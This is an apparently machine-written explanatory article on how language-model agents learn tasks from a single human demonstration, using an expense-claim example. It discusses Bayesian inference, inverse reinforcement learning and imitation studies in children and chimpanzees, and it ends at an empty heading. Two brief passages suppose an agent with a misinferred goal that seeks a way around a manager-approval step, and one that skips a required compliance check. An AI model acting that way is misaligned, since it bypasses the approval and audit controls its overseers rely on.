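# Learning a new task from one human demonstration: one-shot imitation by language-model agents

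## What it means to learn a task from one demonstration

In one-shot imitation, a machine performs a new task after a single demonstration of it. The name dates from a 2017 robotics paper, but people who wanted to make programming easier had pursued the same goal for decades. Today the machine is often a language-model agent, in which a language model, usually one that also reads images, operates software or a robot by repeatedly observing the situation, choosing an action and seeing the result. A person does the task once while the agent records it, and the agent must then do that task and others like it alone.

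Suppose an employee wants to claim back an 84-dollar taxi fare. She switches on a recorder, opens her company's expense portal, starts a new claim, picks "taxi" from the list of categories, types the amount and date, attaches the receipt from her downloads folder, checks the total and presses Submit. The recorder keeps the screen images, her clicks and keystrokes, and her voice if she talks as she works. Two weeks later, she asks the agent to file a 612-dollar hotel bill from a conference. Most of the procedure is the same, but the category, amount, date and receipt differ. The hotel form also has a field for the number of nights, and her company requires a manager's approval for anything above 500 dollars, a rule that didn't come up in the taxi claim.

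### The cycle of observing and acting

The agent receives a screenshot, works out some intermediate reasoning and produces an action, such as a click on a button or a line of typed text. The computer carries the action out, and a new screenshot comes back. The Tencent team behind *UI-Mate* (2026), an agent for desktop software, put this cycle into symbols. At step t the agent has the instruction x, a history hₜ of its own recent responses and the current screenshot oₜ, and from these it generates its reasoning rₜ and its action aₜ:

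(rₜ, aₜ) ∼ π(· | x, hₜ, oₜ)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. In these systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The ∼ sign means that the network outputs probabilities and the agent draws its action from them, so the same screen can lead to different clicks. The cycle ends when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. In an experiment, a program then checks the final state of the machine, for example whether there is a claim for 612 dollars with the hotel's receipt attached, and returns a one or a zero.

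A demonstration is a record of one successful performance. In its simplest form, it is a list of observations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took in response. Even a short demonstration can contain many actions. *Work2Skill* (2026) comes with 350 recordings of people doing tasks on a desktop computer. The recordings average one and a half minutes and more than thirty actions each.

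Giving the agent the taxi recording changes the formula only by adding the demonstration, or a digest of it, to the instruction, the history and the screenshot to the right of the bar. The weights stay the same. *UI-Mate* says the demonstration "alters only the conditioning of the policy". This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its input rather than from a change to its weights. The effect disappears when the demonstration is removed from the input.

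### What the "one" counts

In one-shot imitation, a model already trained on much else performs a task new to it after a single demonstration of that task. The "one" counts only demonstrations of the new task, not the earlier training, which for a language-model agent includes enormous quantities of text and images and often many computer sessions. An agent that files the hotel claim after one recording has very likely seen thousands of web forms before. A single demonstration also contains many decisions. The taxi recording, for example, gives about thirty examples of what to do on a particular screen.

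The word "new" is harder to define. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), the paper that named the field, could draw a clear line between tasks and instances because its robot arm only stacked lettered blocks. Each target arrangement of towers was a task, and each starting layout of the blocks on the table was an instance of that task. The demonstration showed one instance and the test used another. Office work has no such clear line. A hotel bill is another instance if the task is "file an expense claim", but a different task if the task is "file a taxi claim". Experiments with software agents differ in how closely the demonstration matches the test. In *UI-Mate*, 33 of the test tasks come with a same-task demonstration, a recording of exactly the task on which the agent is then tested, and 45 come with a variant demonstration, a recording of a related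 task that differs in its details. A success rate on the same-task tests is weak evidence that an agent could handle the employee's hotel bill.

Of the settings related to one-shot imitation, the closest is zero-shot instruction following, where the agent gets the request but no demonstration. People leave necessary details out of requests. In an example from *Work2Skill*, similar to the taxi claim, a user types "submit my reimbursement" without saying where in the company's systems claims are filed, what paperwork this one needs, or which details to double-check before submitting it. A capable agent may guess all of this correctly one time and guess differently the next.

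Few-shot prompting puts several worked examples into the model's input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the standard definitions. GPT-3 received an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot), always with its weights fixed. Much of the improvement came from the first example. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no example, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several; on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the figures were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. One-shot imitation is much harder than these one-shot tests. Each test example was a short question with its answer, and the model had to produce one short piece of text, whereas in the expense portal every action determines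 which screen comes next, and a wrong category on the second screen can put the wrong form on the third. The paper also left open whether a model that benefits from an example is learning a new task or recognising one it met in training, and the term "one-shot imitation" covers both possibilities.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. A developer trains the model further on a data set for the task, which in 2020 typically meant thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The new behaviour then persists without any reminder in the input. A system can be both one-shot and fine-tuned, since "one-shot" specifies how much teaching there was, not where the result is stored, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning for Robots*. Some robot systems use a single demonstration to adjust the weights. Language-model agents usually take the demonstration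 as input instead, so if the company redesigns its portal, the employee can replace her recording without a training run. She may lose accuracy, however. In robotics, at least, *HOST* (2026) describes existing methods of imitation from one video as performing substantially worse than fine-tuning on the specific task.

### Copying actions and inferring goals

One-shot imitation is part of imitation learning, which covers every method of learning a skill from demonstrations. Most of these methods use many demonstrations of one skill. The field has two main branches.

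Behavioural cloning means learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats it as ordinary supervised learning, with situations as the inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct answers. Training adjusts the policy's weights to minimise the average discrepancy between its actions and the demonstrator's. The method assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally. If the demonstrator clicked on the wrong menu and backed out, training treats those actions as correct answers too.

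Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goal that explains observed actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy would be optimal. The weakness of the approach is that often many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The employee's clicks are what one would expect from someone who wants her 84 dollars back, but also from someone who wants the company's books to be right, and these goals call for different actions as soon as a claim needs a manager's approval.

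The hotel claim has a field for the number of nights, which the taxi claim did not have. An agent that only copies the demonstration has nothing to copy there. An agent that understands the aim can look at the hotel's invoice and enter "3". But an agent that has inferred a slightly wrong aim, such as getting the claim through whatever happens, can competently look for a way around the approval step.

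Neither branch literally describes what happens when a language-model agent reads a recording. Nobody refits the agent's weights to those thirty actions, and no algorithm solves for a reward function. Behavioural cloning happens earlier, during training. *UI-Mate*, for example, learned first from verified records of successful sessions and then by trial and error. Once the taxi recording is in its input, the agent may behave as if it is copying, pursuing a goal, or doing some of both, and finding out which requires testing.

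### From macros to agents

A macro recorder also works from one demonstration. It stores the keystrokes and mouse clicks and plays them back, so if the user next had a hotel bill to claim, it would file the 84-dollar taxi claim again. In *Watch What I Do*, Allen Cypher (1993) called such tools "too literal". He describes a macro that copies a document by dragging its icon from one screen position to another. After the user moves some windows, the same drag puts a list of phone numbers into a folder of price lists.

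Cypher's alternative was programming by demonstration, in which the computer turns the recorded actions into a general program. The first such system, David Smith's Pygmalion, dates from 1975. A macro stores "cells A1 to A15", but a generalised program would store "all the rows above the total" and still work after a new colleague was added to the list. The main challenge, in Cypher's account, was to infer the user's intent. Someone who selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in an email may mean the subject line, any subject that begins with "Re:", or every message about that meeting. A recording also shows only one path through a procedure that may have several, and it does not capture how the user decided to take that path. The systems of the day handled these problems with help from the user. One compared several examples, another had the user choose from a list of interpretations,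 and a third asked for confirmation.

In the foreword to the same book, the computer scientist Alan Kay wrote that macro recorders were everywhere but programming by example still did not exist. Kay expected that large models of human common sense would one day be coupled to user interfaces and recognise what people were trying to do, though it remained to be seen whether they could do so without being told the goal. Eight years later, Lieberman (2001), in *Your Wish is My Command*, still named generalisation as the field's central problem.

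Narration offered a way to learn a task from one example. *One-Shot Procedure Learning from Instruction and Observation* (Jung, Allen and colleagues, 2006) describes PLOW, a system that watched a user order a book through a purchase form while the user explained the steps. When the user said "put the author here" and typed a name, PLOW could identify the name as a parameter, a value that changes from one use to the next, and match it to the value in the author field of the earlier form. The user marked the start of a subtask by saying "Now let me show you how to find the other information" and its end by saying "we're done here". A sentence with "if" gave the system a condition that the actions in a single run could not have shown.

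The researchers then tested the part of the procedure that finds the book's page in an online shop. PLOW succeeded for 97.5% of 162 randomly chosen books at Amazon and 96% of 155 at Barnes & Noble. A macro recorder succeeded for 61.3% and 36.4%, even though the researchers had let it swap in the new author and title. It was a weak baseline because it identified a link by its position on the page (the 23rd, for instance) and went wrong whenever the page changed. A commercial tool without narration reached 96% and 99%, but teaching it took more than five times as many interactions. In this experiment, then, narration mainly saved the teacher effort. The test also changed only the book and kept the procedure the same, which is like going from one taxi fare to another and is a much smaller change than going to the hotel.

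Duan and colleagues gave the problem its present name and form in 2017. Earlier imitation learning had treated each skill separately. Duan and colleagues instead trained one network on many block-stacking tasks so that it could take a demonstration of a new task as part of its input and perform that task. They justified using demonstrations partly by arguing that language technology could not yet describe a complex task to a robot precisely.

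That reason matters much less now, because current agents follow detailed written instructions well. The remaining reason is that people find such instructions hard to write. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave an agent 85 slide-editing tasks. A demonstration made no measurable difference on the 42 tasks with precise descriptions. It did help on the 43 with vague ones, such as making a slide "look more professional", but only when the researchers had sorted the recorded steps into labelled groups. The experiment was small and covered one application, but it suggests that a recording is useful because it includes what the user would not have thought to write down.

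The idea reached ordinary subscribers in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's Codex desktop app gained a recording feature in June, according to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026). The first example in OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation is filing an expense. Android Authority reported in *Forget prompts* (2026) that Anthropic followed with a similar feature in July.

An employee who shows an agent how to claim a hotel bill needs to know whether she has taught it a sequence of clicks, a procedure or a goal. She also needs to know whether what she taught will transfer to a claim with a different amount, a different form and a rule she never showed it, and when she can trust it to submit a claim unsupervised.

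## What one demonstration leaves undecided

When an employee records herself filing a taxi claim, she shows the agent the actions that completed the task once, but those actions don't fully define the task. A task also has a goal, which is the result the person wants; parameters, such as the amount; constraints that rule out some ways of reaching the goal; branches for cases that arise only sometimes; and a condition for being finished.

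Suppose the expense form has an "approver" field, where the employee picked Dana. The approver only gets a copy of a small claim but has to agree before the company pays a large one. The table shows how much of the task the taxi recording contains.

| Part of the task | In the taxi recording | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim for 84 dollars is in the portal | Whether she wants the money, accurate books or both |
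| Parameters | One category, amount, date, receipt and approver | Which of these change next time, and what determines them |
| Constraints | Nothing she did broke a rule | Which shortcuts she avoided on purpose |
| Branches | The path for a small claim with a receipt | What to do above 500 dollars, or without a receipt |
| Finish | She presses Submit and stops | Whether the task ends with the click, the confirmation or the payment |

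Constraints are the hardest part to recover, because they concern actions that nobody took. The employee didn't claim the same fare twice or rename her downloads folder, but the recording looks the same whether she avoided these things on principle or never thought of them. Identifying what counts as finished is also harder than it looks. In *UI-Mate*, the agent moves to the next subtask when the screen meets a stated condition, regardless of how many steps it has taken, but somebody first has to infer that condition from the recording.

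A single recording can be strong evidence for some rules over others. The employee typed 84, the amount on the receipt. If she copies amounts from receipts, that match was certain. If she had typed an unrelated whole number between 1 and 200, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 200. But the recording can't distinguish between rules that lead to the same actions on every screen she recorded and different actions on the next claim.

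### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn that trouble into an argument that one-shot imitation is impossible:

1. One performance fits many different tasks.
2. Nothing in the recording selects among the tasks that fit it.
3. So nobody can learn the task from the recording.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", posed in 1955, supports premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the former predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be green and the latter that it will be blue. Similarly, the taxi recording fits a rule that expense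 claims go to Dana until the end of the year and to somebody else afterwards.

Neither the form nor the meaning of words like "green" and "grue" shows which are the good predicates. "Grue" is defined with a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to define "green" with one. Goodman's argument establishes this on the assumption that evidence supports a generalisation by supplying instances of it, but it doesn't make the blue prediction sensible. Goodman's own answer was that people rightly prefer predicates like "green", which they have used in many past predictions, and that this record of use, or entrenchment, breaks the tie. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, rejects this answer as inadequate. Whatever breaks the tie comes from outside the observations, and that matters more for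 the sceptic's purposes than whether Goodman's answer works.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with goals, and the condition that Ng and Russell gave in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows why. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward that a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy π from then on. The policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when

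Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every action a.

Even a reward function that assigns zero reward to everything passes this test, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because it makes every policy optimal. To address this, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a heuristic, as they acknowledged, because the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer a wide margin. Their result also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Two of their three algorithms need her entire policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and only the third works from a finite set of observed runs.

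Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that people act optimally. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. For example, a competent employee who wants her 84 dollars makes the same clicks as one who wants to lose 84 dollars but always does the opposite of what would achieve her goal.

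Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the backwards employee. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and turning a planner and a reward function into their opposites adds very little to a program. They also argued that some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. This second claim is weaker because it is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Both claims depend on a "reasonable" programming language, a notion they left partly to intuition. To choose between explanations, they propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from the behaviour alone.

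Some of these results are more relevant to the taxi claim than others. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who knows the person's policy and the environment completely. Such an observer would already know what the employee does with a hotel bill and could file it for her without knowing why she wants it filed. The agent with one recording has Goodman's more ordinary problem of not knowing what she would do on a screen she hasn't recorded. Her reward function matters when the agent has to handle a case that she would get wrong or has never considered.

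The sceptic's conclusion also needs a third premise, that the learner has nothing except the recording, but a language-model agent has much more to draw on.

### Adding what the agent already knows

Bayes' rule shows how much the recording contributes and how much the agent brings to it. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible rule before it sees the recording. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

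P(rule | recording) = P(recording | rule) × P(rule) / P(recording).

Three possible rules for the approver field illustrate this, with invented prior probabilities in parentheses. The approver could always be Dana (0.2). It could be the claimant's manager, who for this employee is Dana (0.6). Or Dana could approve claims under 100 dollars and the finance office the rest (0.2). Under each rule, the 84-dollar taxi claim is certain to go to Dana, so every likelihood is 1 and the recording leaves the probabilities unchanged, as premise 2 correctly implies for this question.

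Even when the agent is unsure of the rule, it can be more sure of the next action, because different rules often give the same answer in a particular case. For the employee's 612-dollar hotel bill, both "always Dana" and "the claimant's manager" give Dana, so entering Dana has a 0.8 probability of being right.

Suppose the agent sees that the 612-dollar claim also went to Dana. This has a likelihood of 0 under the under-100 rule, so that rule drops out. The other two rules keep their 0.2 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum of 0.8 gives 0.25 for "always Dana" and 0.75 for "the claimant's manager". The remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the employee's own claims as long as Dana is her manager, but it matters if she changes teams or if a colleague who reports to Omar uses the agent.

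The ratio of 1 to 3 between those two rules came from the invented priors and did not change. If the priors were swapped, the same two claims would leave "always Dana" at 0.75. Observations that both rules predict equally well cannot separate them, however many the agent collects. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect with a task in which a learner had to work out from examples whether a hidden operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with numbers that wrap round at 17 as hours do at 12. The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three operations, so even 64 such examples provide no evidence about which one is in use. A single example on which the operations disagreed cut the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner gave to the wrong operations from two thirds to 4%, even though a few of the answers in the examples were wrong. Small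 neural networks trained for the task learned much less from one such example, with an error of 50%, which fell to 0.3% after 64.

The team found a similar pattern in a large language model. It gave Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen model pairs of countries and sports and asked it to complete a new pair. With eight pairs that several rules could explain, the model was right 20% of the time, no better than the 27% it reached with two. With eight pairs that pointed to one rule, it was right 60% of the time. Ambiguous examples sometimes helped. On a task about companies and people, a smaller Qwen model improved from 74% to 82% as their number grew from two to eight, but it reached 99% with the clearer ones. Ten recordings of the employee's own taxi claims would likewise leave the approver ambiguous, just as repeating the example of 0 and 0 ten times would leave the rule ambiguous.

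A lot therefore depends on the prior. A language model gets its prior from training on text that includes a great deal of writing about offices, forms, managers and what people want from them. That text contains people's judgements about which actions were sensible and which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks those judgements because it only watches behaviour. Taking the text as a guide to what people want is still a normative assumption, but a much more modest one than guessing from clicks alone would require.

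The models do use this background knowledge. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three of them a building task with instructions that left out details. When the speaker expected listeners to fill the gaps in the usual way, GPT did so in 98% of cases, Claude in 92% and Gemini in 89%, without any examples. But *Just Like This* (2026), which concerns demonstration in graphics software, points out that someone who knows how objects usually behave doesn't yet know how a particular user wants them to behave.

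### Stating the goal and talking through the steps

The employee could write the missing part down. The sentence "each claim goes to the claimant's manager" eliminates the other two rules. But if she could be relied on to write such sentences, she would hardly need to record anything. In the slide-editing experiment by Xing and colleagues, demonstrations were useful only where the written request was vague. In practice, the words and the recording are both incomplete, so what matters is whether each supplies what the other lacks.

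*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user says "Stay away" without naming what to avoid, and guides the arm along a path. From the path alone, the robot can't tell whether the user wanted to avoid the laptop, avoid the person or simply follow a curve. The researchers gave a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to explain the difference. If the demonstrated path swings wide around the laptop, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". It produced the right completion 76.4% of the time, averaging 1.12 suggestions per case.

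In a second step, the model chose which parts of the scene the robot should attend to. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of relevant parts it found, was 0.67 with the vague instructions, 0.78 with the completed ones and 0.88 with fully clear ones. The test was easy, with six preferences that each concerned a single object and ten demonstrations for each preference. Even so, roughly one vague instruction in four stayed unresolved or was resolved incorrectly.

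The comparison with the shortest path also applies to office work. An agent knows how someone would enter a claim in the portal if that were their only goal, so any extra step the employee takes calls for an explanation. If she opens the receipt and scrolls to the tax number before typing, the number probably matters.

Narration lets users explain a step while they perform it. Like PLOW's users, the employee could state a condition aloud, such as "it's under 500, so nobody has to sign this off" as she passes the approver field. From that remark, the agent can learn that larger amounts need approval, a case the recording doesn't show. *QuickLAP* (2025) applies a similar idea when people correct a robot by hand and comment as they do so. Language models work out which features of the scene a remark concerns and how the robot's preferences should change, and the system combines this with the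 physical correction in a Bayesian update. For example, "Stay away from cones" produces a large and confident change. The system assumes that users choose their remarks to bring the robot's preferences closer to their own, which may not be true of people who mutter while they work.

In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that demonstrations were less likely than explanations to convey nuance, but explanations suffered more when teacher and learner perceived different things. If an employee says "the usual person" about a name that she can see and the agent can't, the agent can't tell whom she means, but her click on Dana still shows whom she chose.

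In its *Record & Replay* documentation, OpenAI asks users to state the goal and the inputs that might vary before they record, and to add hidden preferences afterwards, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. This is sensible advice, but it relies on the user to notice her own habits. *Work2Skill* gives some of this work to the agent. When the recording leaves a question open, the agent that writes up the procedure must include either a check that will answer it when the task is run or a plain statement of the limitation. An agent can also ask the user, but this interrupts her.

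### Showing and merely doing

So far the employee has been filing a claim she needed to file anyway while the recorder ran. She might instead choose her actions to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with two ways to teach what an even number is. The examples 2, 2, 2 and the examples 2, 18, 202 are both correct, and someone who picked even numbers at random from a fixed list would be equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw only the first set would probably conclude that "even number" means 2.

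Their model of a teacher builds on the observer's Bayesian inference. An observer who sees a demonstration j gives each reward function R some probability, P_observing(R | j). A teacher who knows the true R favours demonstrations that make this probability high:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α,

where α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the clearest demonstration. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the choice settles on the best one.

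Two experiments tested whether people behave this way. In the first, 59 participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner who would see only their moves could find it. On trials where the route could reveal the goal early, participants who were showing a partner chose such a route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. In the second, 58 participants crossed coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Those who were showing walked over several of the safe colours and doubled back across them, averaging 1.38 repeat visits to a tile, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. They won as many points as the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the tiles' true values better from the paths of participants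 who were showing, even though it modelled all participants as only doing the task.

The principle carries over to the expense portal, although grids are simple and the researchers told these participants exactly what to convey and paid them to do it well. If the employee recorded a 612-dollar claim on behalf of the colleague who reports to Omar, "always Dana" would predict Dana, "the claimant's manager" Omar, and the under-100 rule the finance office. That one recording would distinguish the three rules, which no number of her own taxi claims could do. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument remains true, since some grue-like rule will also fit this recording, but the number of plausible tasks that fit a demonstration depends on what the demonstrator chooses to perform.

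An agent that knows it is watching a lesson can also learn from what the teacher didn't choose. Suppose the employee has the 84-dollar taxi claim and the 612-dollar hotel claim on her desk and picks one to record, and set α to 1 in the formula above. If the under-100 rule were true, recording the taxi claim would leave the rule's probability at 0.2, while recording the hotel claim, which would go to the finance office, would raise it to 1. A teacher would then pick the taxi claim with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or one in six. Under either of the other rules, the same calculation gives four in nine. An agent that knows the teacher chooses this way lowers the under-100 rule's probability from 0.20 to about 0.09 when it sees the taxi claim, even though the same recording changed nothing before.

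This gain depends on the employee having meant to teach. If she recorded whichever claim lay on top of the pile, her choice is no evidence about the rule, and the agent has wrongly discounted a possibility whose probability should have stayed at 0.20. In later work on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues also state explicitly that an observer can learn which steps are essential from a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration only if both sides understand that the performance is meant to convey something.

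### When the usual rule is wrong

A good prior is right for most firms but may be wrong for the employee's. Suppose the firm is small and Dana, one of its managers, approves everyone's claims. The true rule is "always Dana", to which the agent gave a probability of 0.2. When the colleague who reports to Omar borrows the agent, it sends his claim to Omar. The agent reasoned correctly from a reasonable prior, but it made a mistake that no recording of the employee's own claims would have prevented.

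Some odd conventions do show up in the recording, but the agent then has to decide whether they are conventions or mistakes. For example, a firm might want the date on which the employee files the claim, while nearly every other firm wants the date of the ride. Assume the agent gives the firm's convention a prior probability of 0.05. If the employee took the taxi and filed the claim on the same day, the recording fits both conventions. If she rode on Monday, filed on Wednesday and typed Wednesday's date, the firm's convention predicts this with certainty, but under the usual convention it would be a slip. If such a slip has a 2% chance, the comparison is 0.05 × 1 against 0.95 × 0.02, and the probability of the odd convention rises to 0.72. If the chance is 10%, it rises only to 0.34, and the agent will probably "correct" the date on the next claim. How much the agent learns from a surprising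 action depends on how careful it takes the demonstrator to be, and this assumption is a small practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner.

Besides a slip or a general rule, the action might be an exception for this case only. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, built a setting in which they could compute the right answer. A learner sees yes-or-no labels, a few of them wrong by chance, for the numbers 1 to 16, and starts with rules of the form "yes from this number upwards". In one history, every label fits "yes from 4 upwards" except two, both at 15. The exact calculation gives a probability of 0.71 to a rule of another kind, such as "yes from 4 to 14", and 0.21 to an isolated exception at 15. The learner could tell these apart only from a label for 16, which it hasn't seen.

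The researchers also gave such histories to language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models' predictions shifted after the surprising labels, but their decision about whether to consider a richer kind of rule was the same for every history. The same failure to act on an anomaly would be a problem in an agent that has just watched someone do something odd on purpose.

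A firm's private vocabulary causes a similar problem. Tong and colleagues mention speakers of Indian English who write "please revert with the numbers" and mean "reply", while in much of a model's training data "revert" means "undo". They proved that, under certain conditions, examples can overcome an instruction that is consistently odd in this way, because its misleading effect stays fixed while the evidence from the examples grows as more are added. A single demonstration provides little of that evidence.

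Models also differ from people in which rules they favour. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which a grey template indicated the shape to complete. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 settled on the rule "delete the most frequent colour". Grey happened to be the most frequent colour in each of the puzzle's several demonstrations, so the rule fitted them all, but it had nothing to do with what the designers intended. Such a coincidence is even harder to detect from a single demonstration, which is all the employee's agent has.

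## Copying the actions, following the steps or pursuing the goal

An agent that has the employee's taxi recording can imitate her in three ways. It can replay her actions, clicking what she clicked and typing what she typed. It can follow her steps, such as "choose the category" and "attach the receipt", using whatever actions the current screen needs. Or it can pursue her goal, a claim in the portal, by any route. This could be one she has never used, such as forwarding the receipt to an email address that creates claims automatically.

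Two changes to the example show the differences. In one, the portal's designers move the Submit button from the bottom of the form to the top. In the other, the recording shows the employee opening the company's travel guidelines, scrolling to the end and closing them before submitting. She may have been curious about the limit on tips, and the detour may have had nothing to do with filing the claim. Or the company may require everyone to open the guidelines before each claim, and the portal may log this for the auditors.

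| Way of imitating | Submit has moved | The detour was pointless | The detour was required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the actions | Clicks the wrong place | Repeats it and loses a few seconds | Complies |
| Follow the steps | Finds the button | Repeats it and loses a few seconds | Complies |
| Pursue the goal | Finds the button | Skips it | Breaks the rule |

No row gets all three cases right, and better engineering can't fix this. The recording is the same whether the detour was pointless or required, but the right behaviour is different, so an agent that treats all detours alike must get one of the cases wrong. Even if obeying company rules is part of the goal, an agent pursuing that goal would have to know about the rule before it would open the guidelines, and it can't learn the rule from her clicks alone.

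Skipping a required detour may get the claim rejected, which is worse than wasting a few seconds on a pointless one. That is a reason for the agent to keep steps it can't explain, as long as repeating them does no harm. If the detour had been a message asking Dana about that particular taxi ride, repeating it would send Dana the same puzzling message with every claim.

### What chimpanzees and children copy

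Psychologists made a similar distinction in studies of how animals and children learn by watching. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, define imitation as copying some aspect of the form of an action, and emulation as trying to reproduce its result without copying the details. Imitation in this narrower sense covers both replaying actions and following steps, while emulation corresponds to pursuing the goal.

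An experimenter can find out which of these a learner does by including a useless step in the demonstration. Horner and Whiten built a puzzle box with one hole in the top and another in the front. The demonstrator removed a bolt and pushed a stick into the top hole, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let a learner see that the stick in the top hole never came near the reward.

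Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda each watched three demonstrations before their first attempt. The six that started with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless hole, which fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. The other six started with the clear box and had a median of 0%, which rose only to 8% with the opaque box. This suggests that they remembered how the box worked. Sixteen children aged three and four behaved differently. Those who started with the opaque box had a median of 71% with it and 80% with the clear one. They copied the useless step even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room.

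The chimpanzees showed that the same learner can copy one part of a demonstration in detail and skip another because it does nothing. The front door could slide or lift, and each animal saw only one method. Those that saw the demonstrator lift the door lifted it themselves a median of 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those that saw it slide. With the clear box, they mostly ignored the useless hole but still usually opened the door as the demonstrator had.

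Horner and Whiten suggest that the children took the useless step to be intentional. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds saw a single demonstration, heard the demonstrator say "Oops" after a mistaken action, and left that action out. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes adults also copying useless steps with the same kind of transparent box, without knowing they were in an experiment. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* describes an experiment that separated actions from results more directly. Some participants saw the opening actions performed on a tube that stayed shut, some saw only the opened tube, and some saw both. Chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result, while children often reproduced the actions.

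A more ambitious claim is that learners copy an odd action only when they see nothing that forced it. In 2002, the psychologists György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 27 infants aged 14 months watch an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself with both hands. The psychologists concluded that infants evaluate whether an action is rational, and infer that an adult who uses her head must have a reason to, unless her hands are full and she has no choice.

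An agent would need this kind of reasoning to deal with detours, but the evidence that infants use it has weakened. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment and got much the same result: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when they were not. The researchers then let 15 other infants play with the blanket-wrapped adult for five minutes beforehand, and 11 of them copied the head touch even though her hands were still occupied. Reasoning about her constraints would not explain the increase, so the researchers concluded that the strange outfit had distracted the infants in the original version.

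A later experiment, in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference between infants who saw the adult's hands covered (10 of 20 copied the action) and those who saw them uncovered (4 of 10). These groups are small, and the rival explanations have critics too. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, dispute one that depends on whether the infant's posture matches the adult's. The dispute matters for testing software agents, because an agent that skips a pointless detour may seem to have reasoned about the employee's motives when it has only missed an inconspicuous part of the recording.

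The puzzle box is the more useful guide to the expense claim because a company portal is also opaque. The agent sees the form but not the auditors' log or the accounting system behind it, so it often can't tell whether a step had any effect. The chimpanzees copied more when they couldn't see how the box worked. An agent that did the same would open the travel guidelines every time, and opening them unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than skipping them when they were needed.

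### Replay that checks the screen

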